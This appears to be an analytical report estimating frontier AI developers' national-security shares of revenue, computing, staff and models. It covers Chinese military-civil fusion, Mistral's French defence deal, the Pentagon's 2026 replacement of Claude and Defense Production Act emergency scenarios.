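
Through its policy of military-civil fusion, China aims to join its civilian and military industries so that the army can draw on both. Some American critics conclude that every large Chinese developer is in effect a national-security channel, meaning a route by which defence or intelligence bodies pay for, host, direct or get special access to AI work.

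McFaul and Bresnick found the PLA seeking models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, and note that commercial labs, not the government, develop China's most capable models. If the PLA wants the best Chinese AI, it therefore has to get it from those companies. The government encourages civilian firms to adapt their products for military use by offering subsidies and tax breaks, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organisations to support intelligence work.

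Institutions with few known military links also take part. East China Normal University, which an Australian think tank rated a low risk for defence ties, won five AI contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles perceive their surroundings.

The contract data fit the "every large developer" claim less well. Eleven of the top fifteen suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. Of the 243 nontraditional vendors, 208 had less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum that shareholders commit to a company. They look more like specialist contractors than large AI developers. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether the fusion policy had brought these vendors into defence work. China's whole technology industry grew quickly in the same years, and private firms still face high barriers to selling major weapons.

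The subsidies can support either side. They show that the government wants civilian companies to do military work, but they also suggest that these companies weren't already doing much of it.

Nontraditional vendors aren't always independent of the state either. Sichuan Tengden, which sold a combat drone to the PLA's missile force, counts as one, but a former deputy chief designer at AVIC founded it and two provincial-level governments invested in it.

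The downloads are the most ambiguous evidence. A PLA unit that runs DeepSeek on its own servers counts as a national-security channel because a military body hosts the model, but DeepSeek did not have to agree to this, and a foreign army could do the same. The claim is therefore fairly plausible if it is about what the PLA can obtain, but the public evidence doesn't support it if it is about how every developer spends its time and money. Counting all of a developer's activity as military would give DeepSeek a share of 100%, the same as a company that made only missile software.

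The choice also affects sanctions. Most of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in the CSET data face no US sanctions. Bresnick observed in CSET's *China is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* that a "sledgehammer approach" was gaining momentum in Washington "because it's easy". Broad restrictions would also hit companies and universities with no proven military work.

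### Mistral's agreement with the French armed forces

Mistral also publishes open-weight models, but the French armed forces ministry has signed an agreement with the company. They began with a memorandum on closer strategic ties in March 2025, which the ministry announced. A framework agreement followed that December. It lasts three years, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*, and AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, manages it.

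The agreement lets the armed forces and the ministry's other departments use Mistral's models, software and services. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports that it also covers the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office ONERA and the navy's hydrographic service. These bodies also do civilian work. The Atomic Energy Commission, for example, designs France's nuclear warheads but also researches reactors, so only part of what it buys would count as defence activity.

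Mistral's products are to run on French infrastructure, either on the ministry's premises or in a private cloud, and Mistral can tune its models on defence data. Much of the computing may therefore happen on machines that Mistral doesn't own, while its engineers install, adapt and support the system. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) also describes joint research on robotics, embedded systems and models that handle images as well as text. Defence could well account for a larger share of Mistral's staff time than of its computing power.

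The ministry could have used some of Mistral's models without any agreement. Their open licences let organisations download them and run them on their own systems, according to TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal*. The ministry is presumably paying for the closed models, the surrounding software and the engineers' help.

### A revenue share for Mistral

Press reports on Mistral's agreement give no value. Some French defence contracts do have a published maximum. For example, a notice on TED, the EU's procurement website, lists up to €201.25 million for a framework agreement with Airbus Helicopters for spare parts. Even if Mistral's maximum were published, it would only be a ceiling on later orders.

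Revenue is easier to estimate. Mistral's finance chief said in September 2026 that the company was on track for $1 billion of annual recurring revenue by the end of the year (Landauro and Howcroft, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*). *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round* (Deutscher, 2026) cites an April forecast of $80 million a month by year-end, or $960 million a year. The two figures are close, but both are forecasts from the company.

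With $1 billion as the total, every $10 million a year from the ministry adds one percentage point to the share. The table tries four guesses. Two of them assume that the ministry has 250,000 staff and pays $191 a year per user, the government price of ChatGPT Enterprise before OpenAI's $1 offer:

| Guess | Payments per year | Share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry pays as much as Mistral's average business customer | $8 million | 0.8% |
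| 17% of staff have a licence, matching regular use of GenAI.mil | $8 million | 0.8% |
| All staff have a licence | $48 million | 4.8% |
| The agreement is worth as much as the helicopter deal, over three years | $78 million | 7.8% |

The average in the top row comes from dividing $1 billion by Mistral's 125 or so business customers. It matches the second row by coincidence, since neither guess is based on what the ministry has ordered. A share of around 1% is plausible. The helicopter figure looks far too high for software, but the public record can't rule it out. Mistral is a private company, so it doesn't have to disclose its large customers the way Anthropic did in its prospectus. The lower bound is zero, because no order under the agreement is public.

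Mistral's actual revenue for 2026 will be below $1 billion, because the company was growing throughout the year. If it comes to $600 million, the same $8 million would be 1.3% of revenue. The wide share could be higher still, because Airbus, which makes military aircraft as well as airliners, is a Mistral customer.

Mistral is small, so its defence share is unusually sensitive to a single contract. The ministry's $8 million is 0.8% of Mistral's forecast revenue of $1 billion, but it would be about 0.02% of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter pace. A large computing deal could also shrink Mistral's share quickly. In July Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe, and it's unclear whether the forecast includes any of that money. If Microsoft paid $1 billion a year on top of the forecast, the ministry's share of revenue would fall to 0.4%.

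## The Pentagon's change of AI suppliers in 2026: a test of speed

Most of the shares estimated so far cover a single month, quarter or year, so they are little help in judging how quickly military AI work can move or grow. The best public test of speed is the Pentagon's replacement of Claude in 2026. Moving its classified work from Anthropic to other developers took just over seven months, during a war in which the military was using Claude. In June, an export order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for every customer within a day. That shutdown did not involve a purchase by any defence or intelligence body.

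### From the break to the last Claude system

The military's Maven system had included Claude since 2024, according to Futurism's *Killer Claude*, which draws on Washington Post reporting. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) calls Claude the first frontier model on highly restricted government networks, though Microsoft had reportedly put GPT-4 on a top-secret intelligence cloud some months earlier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later recalled a "whoa moment" when its leaders realised how much they relied on Anthropic (Ma, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, 2026).

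When the Pentagon and Anthropic split over the company's limits on military use, President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out the company's models, according to *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026). The announcement came on the eve of the Iran war, according to Fortune (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Days since the break | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Trump's order; OpenAI agrees to a classified deployment |
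| 28 February | 1 | The Iran war begins |
| 1 May | 63 | The Pentagon announces classified-network agreements with eight companies |
| 15 June | 108 | The Pentagon says it has moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows |
| 10 September | 195 | Michael puts the figure at about 90% |
| 5 October | 220 | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products |

The Pentagon finished removing Claude, by its own account, but late. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC report, says the Pentagon missed its original target of the end of August because so many systems contained Claude. In September Michael promised completion by the end of that month. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese report, says several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran.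 That makes the delay about five weeks against the first target and a few days against the second.

Outsiders can't inspect classified systems to check the Pentagon's statement. It is also unclear whether the statement covers the National Security Agency, which was reportedly still using Mythos in the spring.

Forecasts of how long it would take to replace Claude had varied widely. Shortly before the break, an official admitted that replacing it quickly would be difficult because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). In March, Michael predicted minimal disruption, as MeriTalk reported. The same month, Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) reported a much longer estimate from people who worked with the model. Eighteen months would have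 meant September 2027, so the users were too pessimistic about removing Claude. They may have been more accurate about rebuilding everything that depended on it, because a unit can stop using Claude by abandoning a tool instead of replacing it.

### Claude and Maven in the Iran war

Maven gave the military precise coordinates for missile strikes in Iran and ranked targets by importance, according to the Post's sources. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used Claude for tasks including "target identification". Claude also helped sort satellite images and drone footage, according to 吳's summary of the BBC report.

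Claude had a narrower role in this than "AI-run targeting" might suggest. Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It ran on top of existing software and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. A summary that lists the wrong building first can still do great harm if nobody checks it.

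Two sources told the Post that the military would keep using Claude in Maven, despite the ban, until a replacement was ready, as McNamee reported. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to start moving the Iran operations to other products, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

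Anthropic could apparently see little of this use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether Claude had played a role in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war.

### Why replacing a model takes months

Replacing the model itself is quick. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". The steps before and after the replacement take most of the time.

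A new model needs security approval before it can be used with secret data. Kahn described software changes at the Pentagon as "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Several of the replacements had taken steps towards classified use before the break. Microsoft already had approval to offer OpenAI's models at the highest classification level, and xAI had reached an agreement for classified systems by 23 February, four days before the break, according to an Axios report cited in Warren's (2026) letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Without those earlier steps, the migration would probably have taken longer.

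Installing a model is harder on an isolated network, which has no ordinary internet connection. Somebody has to bring the model's files onto the network and find enough approved chips to run them, then repeat the work for later versions.

The agreements of 1 May covered this stage. According to the War Department's announcement, the eight companies agreed to provide resources for deployment at Impact Levels 6 and 7. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some were already on contract but others were still settling the details. Warren pointed out that one of the eight, Reflection, had not yet publicly released a model.

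On 8 June, well after the announcement, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models on classified systems. A sensible test would give the old and new models the same intelligence reports and compare their mistakes. In July, Warren asked Hegseth what testing of this kind the department does, and complained that it had offered only usage counts as evidence of success.

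Users then have to learn how the new model behaves. Someone who has used Claude for months knows which answers to double-check, but the replacement will make different errors. Kahn worried that users would keep checking for Claude's errors and miss the new ones, especially in the first weeks.

Rebuilding tools is probably the slowest step, because the work differs for every tool. A prompt that reliably produces a table with one model may produce prose with another, and software that needs the table then fails. Capacity reported that Pentagon staff used Claude in software development, analysis and internal automation, often inside other systems. Each of those had to be reworked and certified again.

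### Why Maven moved early

Michael told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", as Vincent reported. The exact date is uncertain. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, by Rozouvan and Barton, reports that a Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude within Maven, but one service's decision doesn't prove that the whole system had changed. WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) says that Palantir had withdrawn Claude from Pentagon platforms by early May. WinBuzzer is a weak source, though that date would fit Michael's account.

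No official has explained why Maven was faster than the rest, but its design probably helped. Palantir runs the platform, so it could change the model once for many users instead of waiting for each office to do it. Those users could keep the same screens, maps and data, which probably made it easier to retrain them. The platform was already on classified networks, so only the new model and its connections needed approval.

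Rebuilding Maven was still a problem. Jeans and Stone of Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude, and that Palantir would have to rewrite parts of the software.

Maven's priority as a wartime targeting system may have mattered as much as design. GenAI.mil is an unclassified system used for routine tasks such as filling in travel forms, and ChatGPT and Grok reached it only on 31 August, according to Vincent. If Michael is right, Maven had by then been running on other models for months, even though approval for secret data is normally harder to get.

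The BBC's sources, however, say Claude was still helping with Iran in October. Both claims can be true if that work ran outside Maven, and Claude was certainly in other systems. Otherwise, either Michael exaggerated or the sources were describing an earlier period.

### What the percentages measure

All the progress figures come from Pentagon officials, who were in a public fight with the company they were replacing and had a strong incentive to show that they could manage without Claude. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the June figure from a post on X. The post appeared a day after Hegseth boasted online of expelling Anthropic "forever", and three days after the export order. Michael also claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster than either, but he offered no test results.

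A more basic problem is that nobody has defined the unit. The June post referred to "AI workflows", which could mean tools, teams, tasks or contracts. Suppose an army runs ten tools on Halden's model. Nine process 1 million tokens a day each, while the tenth, a targeting system, processes 91 million:

| What the army moves | Share of tools | Share of text |
|---|---|---|
| The nine small tools | 90% | 9% |
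| The targeting system | 10% | 91% |

If Maven was the heaviest user of Claude and moved early, the share of text that had moved by September could well have been above 90%. But if the figure counted Maven as hundreds of separate workflows, the remaining 10% could have included some large systems that were hard to change.

The two figures may not count the same things. Vincent presents the September figure as progress on classified systems, while the June post covered more than those. GenAI.mil never offered Claude, so counting its tools among the workflows already "moved" would have raised the total without anyone replacing anything. The figures may also leave out contractors. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, as 程 reported from a memo obtained by Breaking Defense.

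If the unit stayed the same, the first two-thirds of the switch took at most 108 days and the last third took about 112. That slowdown fits how software is usually replaced, with the easy systems first. But the calculation relies on a rounded number, a phrase beginning "at least" and an end date from a press report, so the slowdown could be smaller than it looks.

### One developer's loss and another's gain

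A migration changes each developer's national-security share, but it needn't change the total. Suppose an army pays Halden $300 million a year out of Halden's revenue of $10 billion, and pays nothing to a second invented developer, Corvane, which earns $20 billion. The army then moves everything to Corvane at the same price:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Halden's share | 3.0% | 0% |
| Corvane's share | 0% | 1.5% |
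| Both companies together | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Someone who followed only Corvane would see a new military business, even though the army was using the same amount of AI as before.

The real total probably did rise for a while, because a careful customer keeps the old model running until the new one works and may pay for both. If Halden's army paid both developers in full for one quarter, the combined share for that quarter would be about 2% instead of 1%. Staff time would also rise, because Corvane's engineers would be installing the new system while Halden's were still supporting the old one.

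The Pentagon also wants to keep several suppliers permanently. Michael called reliance on a single model a mistake because the lead in AI can change within weeks. Keeping three models ready on classified networks takes more reserved chips than keeping one, even if soldiers send no more requests. So the military's share of computing capacity could stay higher after the migration while its share of use returns to the old level.

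Some of the work may have moved away from the frontier developers altogether. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals and combatant commanders were suddenly calling small defence AI companies. Moving a contract from Anthropic to one of these firms lowers the frontier developers' combined share, unless the firm builds its product on a frontier model and pays for access.

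This evidence doesn't measure how much the total changed. The May announcement didn't disclose payments, and Warren said in July that the Pentagon had still told Congress almost nothing about what the contracts contained. The war and the push for wider AI use may have raised spending while the Pentagon was changing suppliers, and the "90% moved" figure would be the same whether total use had doubled or stayed flat.

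### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department was apparently concerned that users could get around Fable's safeguards and make it reveal software weaknesses. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said that rival models could find the same weaknesses.

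CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order didn't require a general shutdown. But it applied to foreigners living in the US and even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night to be sure of complying, presumably because it couldn't quickly check each user's nationality. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

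The two models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, had told Roytburg that he expected the two sides to reconcile within 48 hours.

Removing Claude from the Pentagon took 220 days, while removing Fable and Mythos from the whole market took a few hours. Much of the difference is because Anthropic controlled the servers for its commercial models and could cut off access, leaving customers to deal with the disruption. The Pentagon was the customer, and it wanted its systems to keep working throughout the removal.

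The order also affected a different kind of activity. The shares in earlier sections measure what defence and intelligence bodies buy, host or direct. On 12 June the government gained control over who could use a company's leading products, but it bought no extra access and paid for no extra staff or chips. Anthropic's defence revenue didn't rise, and the Pentagon was in fact busy cutting it. What the state can stop therefore needs a separate measure:

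**share the state can stop = activity that a government order could halt ÷ total activity**

Suppose the military supplies 2% of Halden's revenue, but a similar order would force Halden to withdraw two models that bring in 60% of it. The state could then stop far more of Halden's activity than it buys. The 60% would be lower if Halden could reliably separate its American users from everyone else, because it could keep serving the Americans. In principle, another order could name every model Halden sells, so the upper limit on what the state can stop may be close to 100%, subject to what the courts allow.

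Being able to stop a developer's work also gives a government less control than being able to direct it. The government could get Fable switched off, but it hadn't been able to make Anthropic accept military use of Claude for all lawful purposes. Even so, the threat of a shutdown can influence developers that never receive an order. Linthicum thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue the same way.

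Most of the customers who lost Fable and Mythos presumably had nothing to do with defence, so their use belongs in neither the narrow nor the wide share. Counting it would have given Anthropic a large national-security share in the same week the Pentagon announced it had moved most of its work away from Anthropic.

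## How quickly the shares could grow in an emergency

To raise the defence and intelligence share, the government has to buy more or make developers serve it ahead of other customers. US law allows both. Halting a developer's work, as the government did in June, would not be enough. On fairly generous assumptions, the share of a large developer's revenue might rise from about 1% to 4% in a month, 6% in six months and 10% in two years. The share of computing power could rise much faster if the government took over chips that serve commercial customers.

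### Rated orders and allocation

The main legal tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president steer parts of US industry towards national defence. Title I allows rated orders, which a company must fill before its other customers' orders.

The government must first judge that the order is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", a test that the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes as largely up to the president. A 2012 executive order delegates the power to departments. *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), the law firm Covington's account of changes that President Trump made in March 2026, calls that order the government's "operating manual" for the Act. The Commerce Department writes the rules for most industrial goods and services, and the Pentagon places orders under them.

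Each order is rated either DX, for the most urgent programmes, or DO, for the rest, and both go ahead of unrated work. The company normally has 10 working days to accept or reject a DX order and 15 for a DO order. If it accepts, it passes the rating on to its own suppliers. A rated order for model access could therefore also move the developer up the queue at a cloud company.

The company can't charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order. It may refuse a rated order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale or if it doesn't supply the item. The Act also protects it from damages claims by customers whose orders it delays to comply.

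Allocation goes further by letting the government divide up the supply of a product or service. For example, the government could order cloud companies to reserve 5% of their newest chips for defence. Before controlling distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian supply. AI chips could probably pass the scarcity test, since the Pentagon's AI chief said in September that the whole industry was short of computing capacity.

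The Act can also add capacity. Title III provides loans, subsidies and purchase commitments for new production. Title VII allows voluntary agreements between companies. Trump invoked this power for munitions in June, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026). A similar agreement could let AI and cloud companies plan shared capacity with some protection from competition law.

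### An expiry date of 11 December 2026

Most of these powers expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends them. The stopgap funding law that Trump signed on 2 September moved the deadline from 30 September (text in Congressional Record, 2026).

The Act has lapsed before, in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress then extended it through the annual defence policy bill (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). It may be able to do so again. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported on 3 December that Senate leaders were preparing to combine this year's defence bill with another stopgap.

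During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones. The law firm Haynes Boone argues in *Defense Production Act Lapse* that agencies could still place rated orders under contracts that already had a rating. So in an emergency on 12 December, the Pentagon's power over a developer might depend on whether a contract signed months earlier included a rating.

### Emergency contracting and its money

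The Pentagon doesn't need the Act to buy quickly from a willing company. US purchasing law lets an agency skip full competition when its need is unusually urgent, and a letter contract lets work start before the two sides have agreed a price. They normally have to settle the price within about 180 days. The Pentagon can also buy quickly through prototype agreements like those of 2025. OpenAI's had about $198 million unused under its spending ceiling in March 2026.

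A fast contract still needs funding. The stopgap law bars the Pentagon from starting new programmes, entering multiyear contracts or raising production rates, with some exceptions, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* adds that agencies can't begin any activity that had no funding in fiscal 2026. The Pentagon could probably buy more of an AI service it already has, such as GenAI.mil, but a new classified AI programme might have to wait.

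If funding lapses altogether, work continues on contracts that already have money. The government can make new commitments only for excepted activities such as protecting life and property, as the think tank CSIS explains in *How Does the Government Shutdown Impact the U.S. Industrial Base?*. Urgent support for a military operation would probably qualify, but a general expansion of office AI probably wouldn't.

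### The threat to use the Act against Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Officials warned that if it refused, they might designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Act to obtain its technology anyway, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation treats Claude as too risky to buy while using the Act would treat it as essential. The government chose the designation, so no court has ruled on whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to comply.

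There was little precedent for using the Defense Production Act on AI developers. President Biden had invoked it in a 2023 executive order, but only to make them report on large training runs and safety tests, and President Trump later revoked the order.

According to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the strength of the government's legal case depends on what it demands. A rated order for ordinary Claude on Anthropic's usual terms would be the easiest to defend, because the company already sells that service and the Act exists to put defence customers first.

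A demand for the same Claude without the contract's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons is harder to judge. The government could argue that the product is unchanged and that a supplier can't use its terms to defeat a priority order. Anthropic could reply that it has never sold unrestricted access to anyone, so the government is asking for a new product, which the Act doesn't clearly let it demand.

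The most extreme demand would be to force Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety limits. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, because its weights and behaviour would both change. The government could argue from the Act's text, which defines "services" to include developing critical technology. But under the major questions doctrine, US courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance, and the Act, which was written for steel and ammunition, doesn't clearly cover training a model.

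The law firm Jones Walker was much more critical of the threat, calling it probably the most expansive act of AI regulation the US government had ever attempted (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026). That is a strong claim about an order the government never issued, but it explains why a developer might fight a retraining order much harder than an order for more chips.

So the Act is better suited to raising defence's share of revenue and computing power than its share of model versions. It could give the military priority access to an existing model fairly quickly, but litigation over an order for a new version could last months.

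### Three earlier expansions

Past emergencies give some idea of how fast industry can shift. The first two rows compare US defence spending with the size of the whole economy (GDP), and the third covers a single order:

| Expansion | Before | After | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | Under 2% of GDP (fiscal 1940) | About 37% (fiscal 1944) | 4 years |
| Korean War | About 5% of GDP (fiscal 1950) | About 14% (fiscal 1953) | 3 years |
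| General Motors ventilators | None | 30,000 machines | About 5 months |

The Second World War expansion came from both redirecting existing work and adding new work. The US economy grew by more than half between 1940 and 1944. The government also ended civilian car production in February 1942, after factories had built more than 3 million cars in 1941. Annual aircraft output rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944.

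Carmakers stopped making cars quickly, but switching to weapons was slow because factories needed new machine tools, and metal and rubber were scarce. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 but did not reach a rate of about one bomber an hour until 1944.

The retooling problem mostly doesn't apply to AI. The same chip can process a bank's queries in the morning and an army's in the afternoon, as long as the work is unclassified. The shortage of inputs does apply, because a developer needs chips, buildings and electricity to add capacity, and all three take time to obtain.

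During the Korean War, annual US defence spending rose from about $14 billion to about $53 billion without a ban on civilian car production. Supplies of steel, copper and aluminium limited the pace, and from 1951 the government rationed all three among defence and civilian producers. The government also placed orders much faster than suppliers filled them. In an AI build-up, obligations would likewise rise before revenue.

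Congress passed the Act during that war so that the military could re-equip quickly (Schadlow, 2025, *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*). The original version let the government requisition property, set prices and wages, and settle labour disputes. Congress let those powers expire in 1953, so a president who tried to repeat the Korean build-up now would have fewer tools.

The ventilator case is the closest precedent in speed. On 27 March 2020, during the Covid pandemic, Trump used the Defense Production Act to order General Motors to accept ventilator contracts. On 8 April the health department gave the company a $489.4 million contract for 30,000 machines by the end of August. General Motors delivered them at about that time.

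How fast production grew depended on the supply of parts and on training workers. General Motors had never made ventilators, so it used the design of a small specialist, Ventec. The two companies had announced their partnership a week before Trump's order, so it is unclear how much the order sped up production.

Copying software takes almost no time, so an AI developer with enough chips wouldn't face the parts problem. But the ventilator project was quick partly because it used a proven design, and the AI equivalent is running an existing model on more machines rather than training a new one. Many of the ventilators went into storage because hospitals needed fewer than officials had feared. An army could likewise reserve chips that it never uses.

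### Redirecting work and adding work

A defence share can grow in two ways. If a developer's total stays the same and some of its commercial work gives way to defence work:

**share = amount redirected ÷ total**

If the defence work comes on top of everything else:

**share = new work ÷ (total + new work)**

Adding takes more than redirecting to reach the same share, because the new work also makes the total larger. The table uses Anthropic's run-rate revenue of $81 billion at the end of October 2026. Anthropic is shut out of Pentagon work, so it serves here only as an example of a developer that size, and the calculation starts from no defence sales:

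| Target share | Redirected per year | Added per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4.1 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 10% | $8.1 billion | $9 billion |
| 25% | $20.3 billion | $27 billion |
| 50% | $40.5 billion | $81 billion |

Raising the defence and intelligence share to 5% takes nearly the same amount of resources whether the government redirects existing ones or adds new ones, but raising it to 50% takes twice as much by adding. The government can redirect chips within days, while adding computing power requires new machines.

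### How the sums compare with Pentagon budgets

The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request had a separate category for autonomy and AI, totalling $13.4 billion. Reaching a 10% share would take $8.1 billion by redirecting, which is 60% of that total, or $9 billion by adding, which is 67%. But most of the $13.4 billion was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Only about $1.2 billion was for the software that connects and controls them, and much of that had nothing to do with frontier models. The $9 billion is about seven and a half times the amount for software.

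A bigger AI budget therefore need not bring frontier developers much more revenue. If the Pentagon doubled its drone order, its AI budget would rise sharply even if no drone used a model from OpenAI or Google.

The whole defence budget is far larger. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the president's fiscal 2027 request for that bill at about $1.07 trillion, and $9 billion is 0.8% of it. The committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the same bill, lists $47.2 billion for extra munitions. If Congress gave AI the same priority as munitions, it could fund spending equal to 10% of one developer's revenue, and probably of several developers' revenue.

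The Pentagon also asked for about $30.4 billion in fiscal 2027 for Defense Production Act programmes. The largest uses that the Congressional Research Service lists are chemicals ($6.8 billion), strategic materials ($6.4 billion) and missiles and munitions ($5.6 billion). The request might include some computing, but those priorities suggest that AI developers would have to compete for funding with industries whose shortages the Pentagon considers more urgent.

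### The assumptions behind the scenarios

The scenarios use an invented developer because no real one publishes totals for all four of revenue, chips, staff and models. It has $81 billion of annual revenue, 3 million H100-equivalents, 8,000 staff, nine public models and one government-only model. The revenue is Anthropic's run-rate. The chip count is roughly Anthropic's December 2025 total multiplied by 2.6 to allow for growth, and the staff number is OpenAI's target for the end of 2026.

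The tables assume that defence and intelligence start at 1% of revenue, computing power and staff time, which is close to the estimates for 2025 and 2026. The entries in each "assumption" column are guesses, not forecasts, about what would happen if the government were in a hurry and the developer cooperated.

### Thirty days

Over 30 days, approved secure sites are the tightest limit. Nobody can build a classified data centre in a month, so classified work has to run on machines already installed at those sites. The developer must also rely on staff who already have clearances.

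| Quantity | Assumption | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | The Pentagon spends $198 million more under an existing agreement, and the developer delivers it all | $266 million ÷ $6.95 billion for the month | 3.8% |
| Computing power | Secure sites provide another 15,000 H100-equivalents; 60,000 move from commercial to unclassified defence work | 105,000 ÷ 3,015,000 | 3.5% |
| Staff | All 160 cleared employees work full time on defence; 160 others move to unclassified projects | 320 ÷ 8,000 | 4% |
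| Versions | The developer changes settings but trains nothing new | 1 ÷ 10, or 2 ÷ 11 if new settings count | 10% or 18% |

The computing share would be 1.5% if it excluded the chips moved to unclassified work. The revenue figure is the most optimistic in the table, because nine months after signing its 2025 agreement with OpenAI, the Pentagon had committed only 1% of the agreement's value.

### Six months

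Within six months, Congress can pass an emergency spending bill, and cloud companies can install more chips in secure buildings that have spare power. Testing then limits growth the most. ChatGPT took 203 days from announcement to launch on GenAI.mil, which is unclassified, and the Pentagon needed 220 days to replace Claude. The shortage of cleared staff limits growth nearly as much, since a full top-secret clearance can easily take more than six months.

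| Quantity | Assumption | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Congress provides an extra $2 billion for this developer | $2.4 billion ÷ $42.5 billion for the half-year | 5.7% |
| Computing power | Secure sites gain 100,000 H100-equivalents; 150,000 move from commercial work | 280,000 ÷ 3,100,000 | 9% |
| Staff | 150 people get temporary clearances and join the 160; 200 others do unclassified work | 510 ÷ 8,000 | 6.4% |
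| Versions | The developer trains two more government-only models and both pass testing | 3 ÷ 12 | 25% |

The money would roughly cover the chips. The extra 250,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $2 billion for six months at $16,000 each per year, the price implied by OpenAI's spending in 2025. That would leave nothing for staff or profit, so the developer would have to charge more, accept a loss or provide fewer chips.

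The estimate in the versions row is probably too high, because it depends on two new models finishing training and passing testing in less time than ChatGPT took to reach an unclassified platform. If neither passes, the share stays at 10%.

### Two years

Two years is long enough to build secure data centres, get security clearances for new staff and test several models. Money becomes the tightest limit, because the developer's commercial business keeps growing, so Congress has to keep increasing defence spending just to hold the share steady. This table assumes that commercial revenue and the numbers of chips, staff and public models all double.

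| Quantity | Assumption | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Defence and intelligence bodies pay $18 billion a year on top of $162 billion of other sales | $18 billion ÷ $180 billion | 10% |
| Computing power | New secure sites add 500,000 H100-equivalents; 300,000 of the developer's 6 million serve unclassified defence work | 800,000 ÷ 6,500,000 | 12.3% |
| Staff | 1,000 cleared and 600 other employees work on defence | 1,600 ÷ 16,000 | 10% |
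| Versions | Six government-only models and 18 public ones | 6 ÷ 24 | 25% |

Amazon plans to build 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity for the US government. With chips like those at Colossus 2, that capacity could hold about three times the 500,000 H100-equivalents at secure sites. One developer could get 500,000 only if Amazon built quickly and other customers didn't fill the space first.

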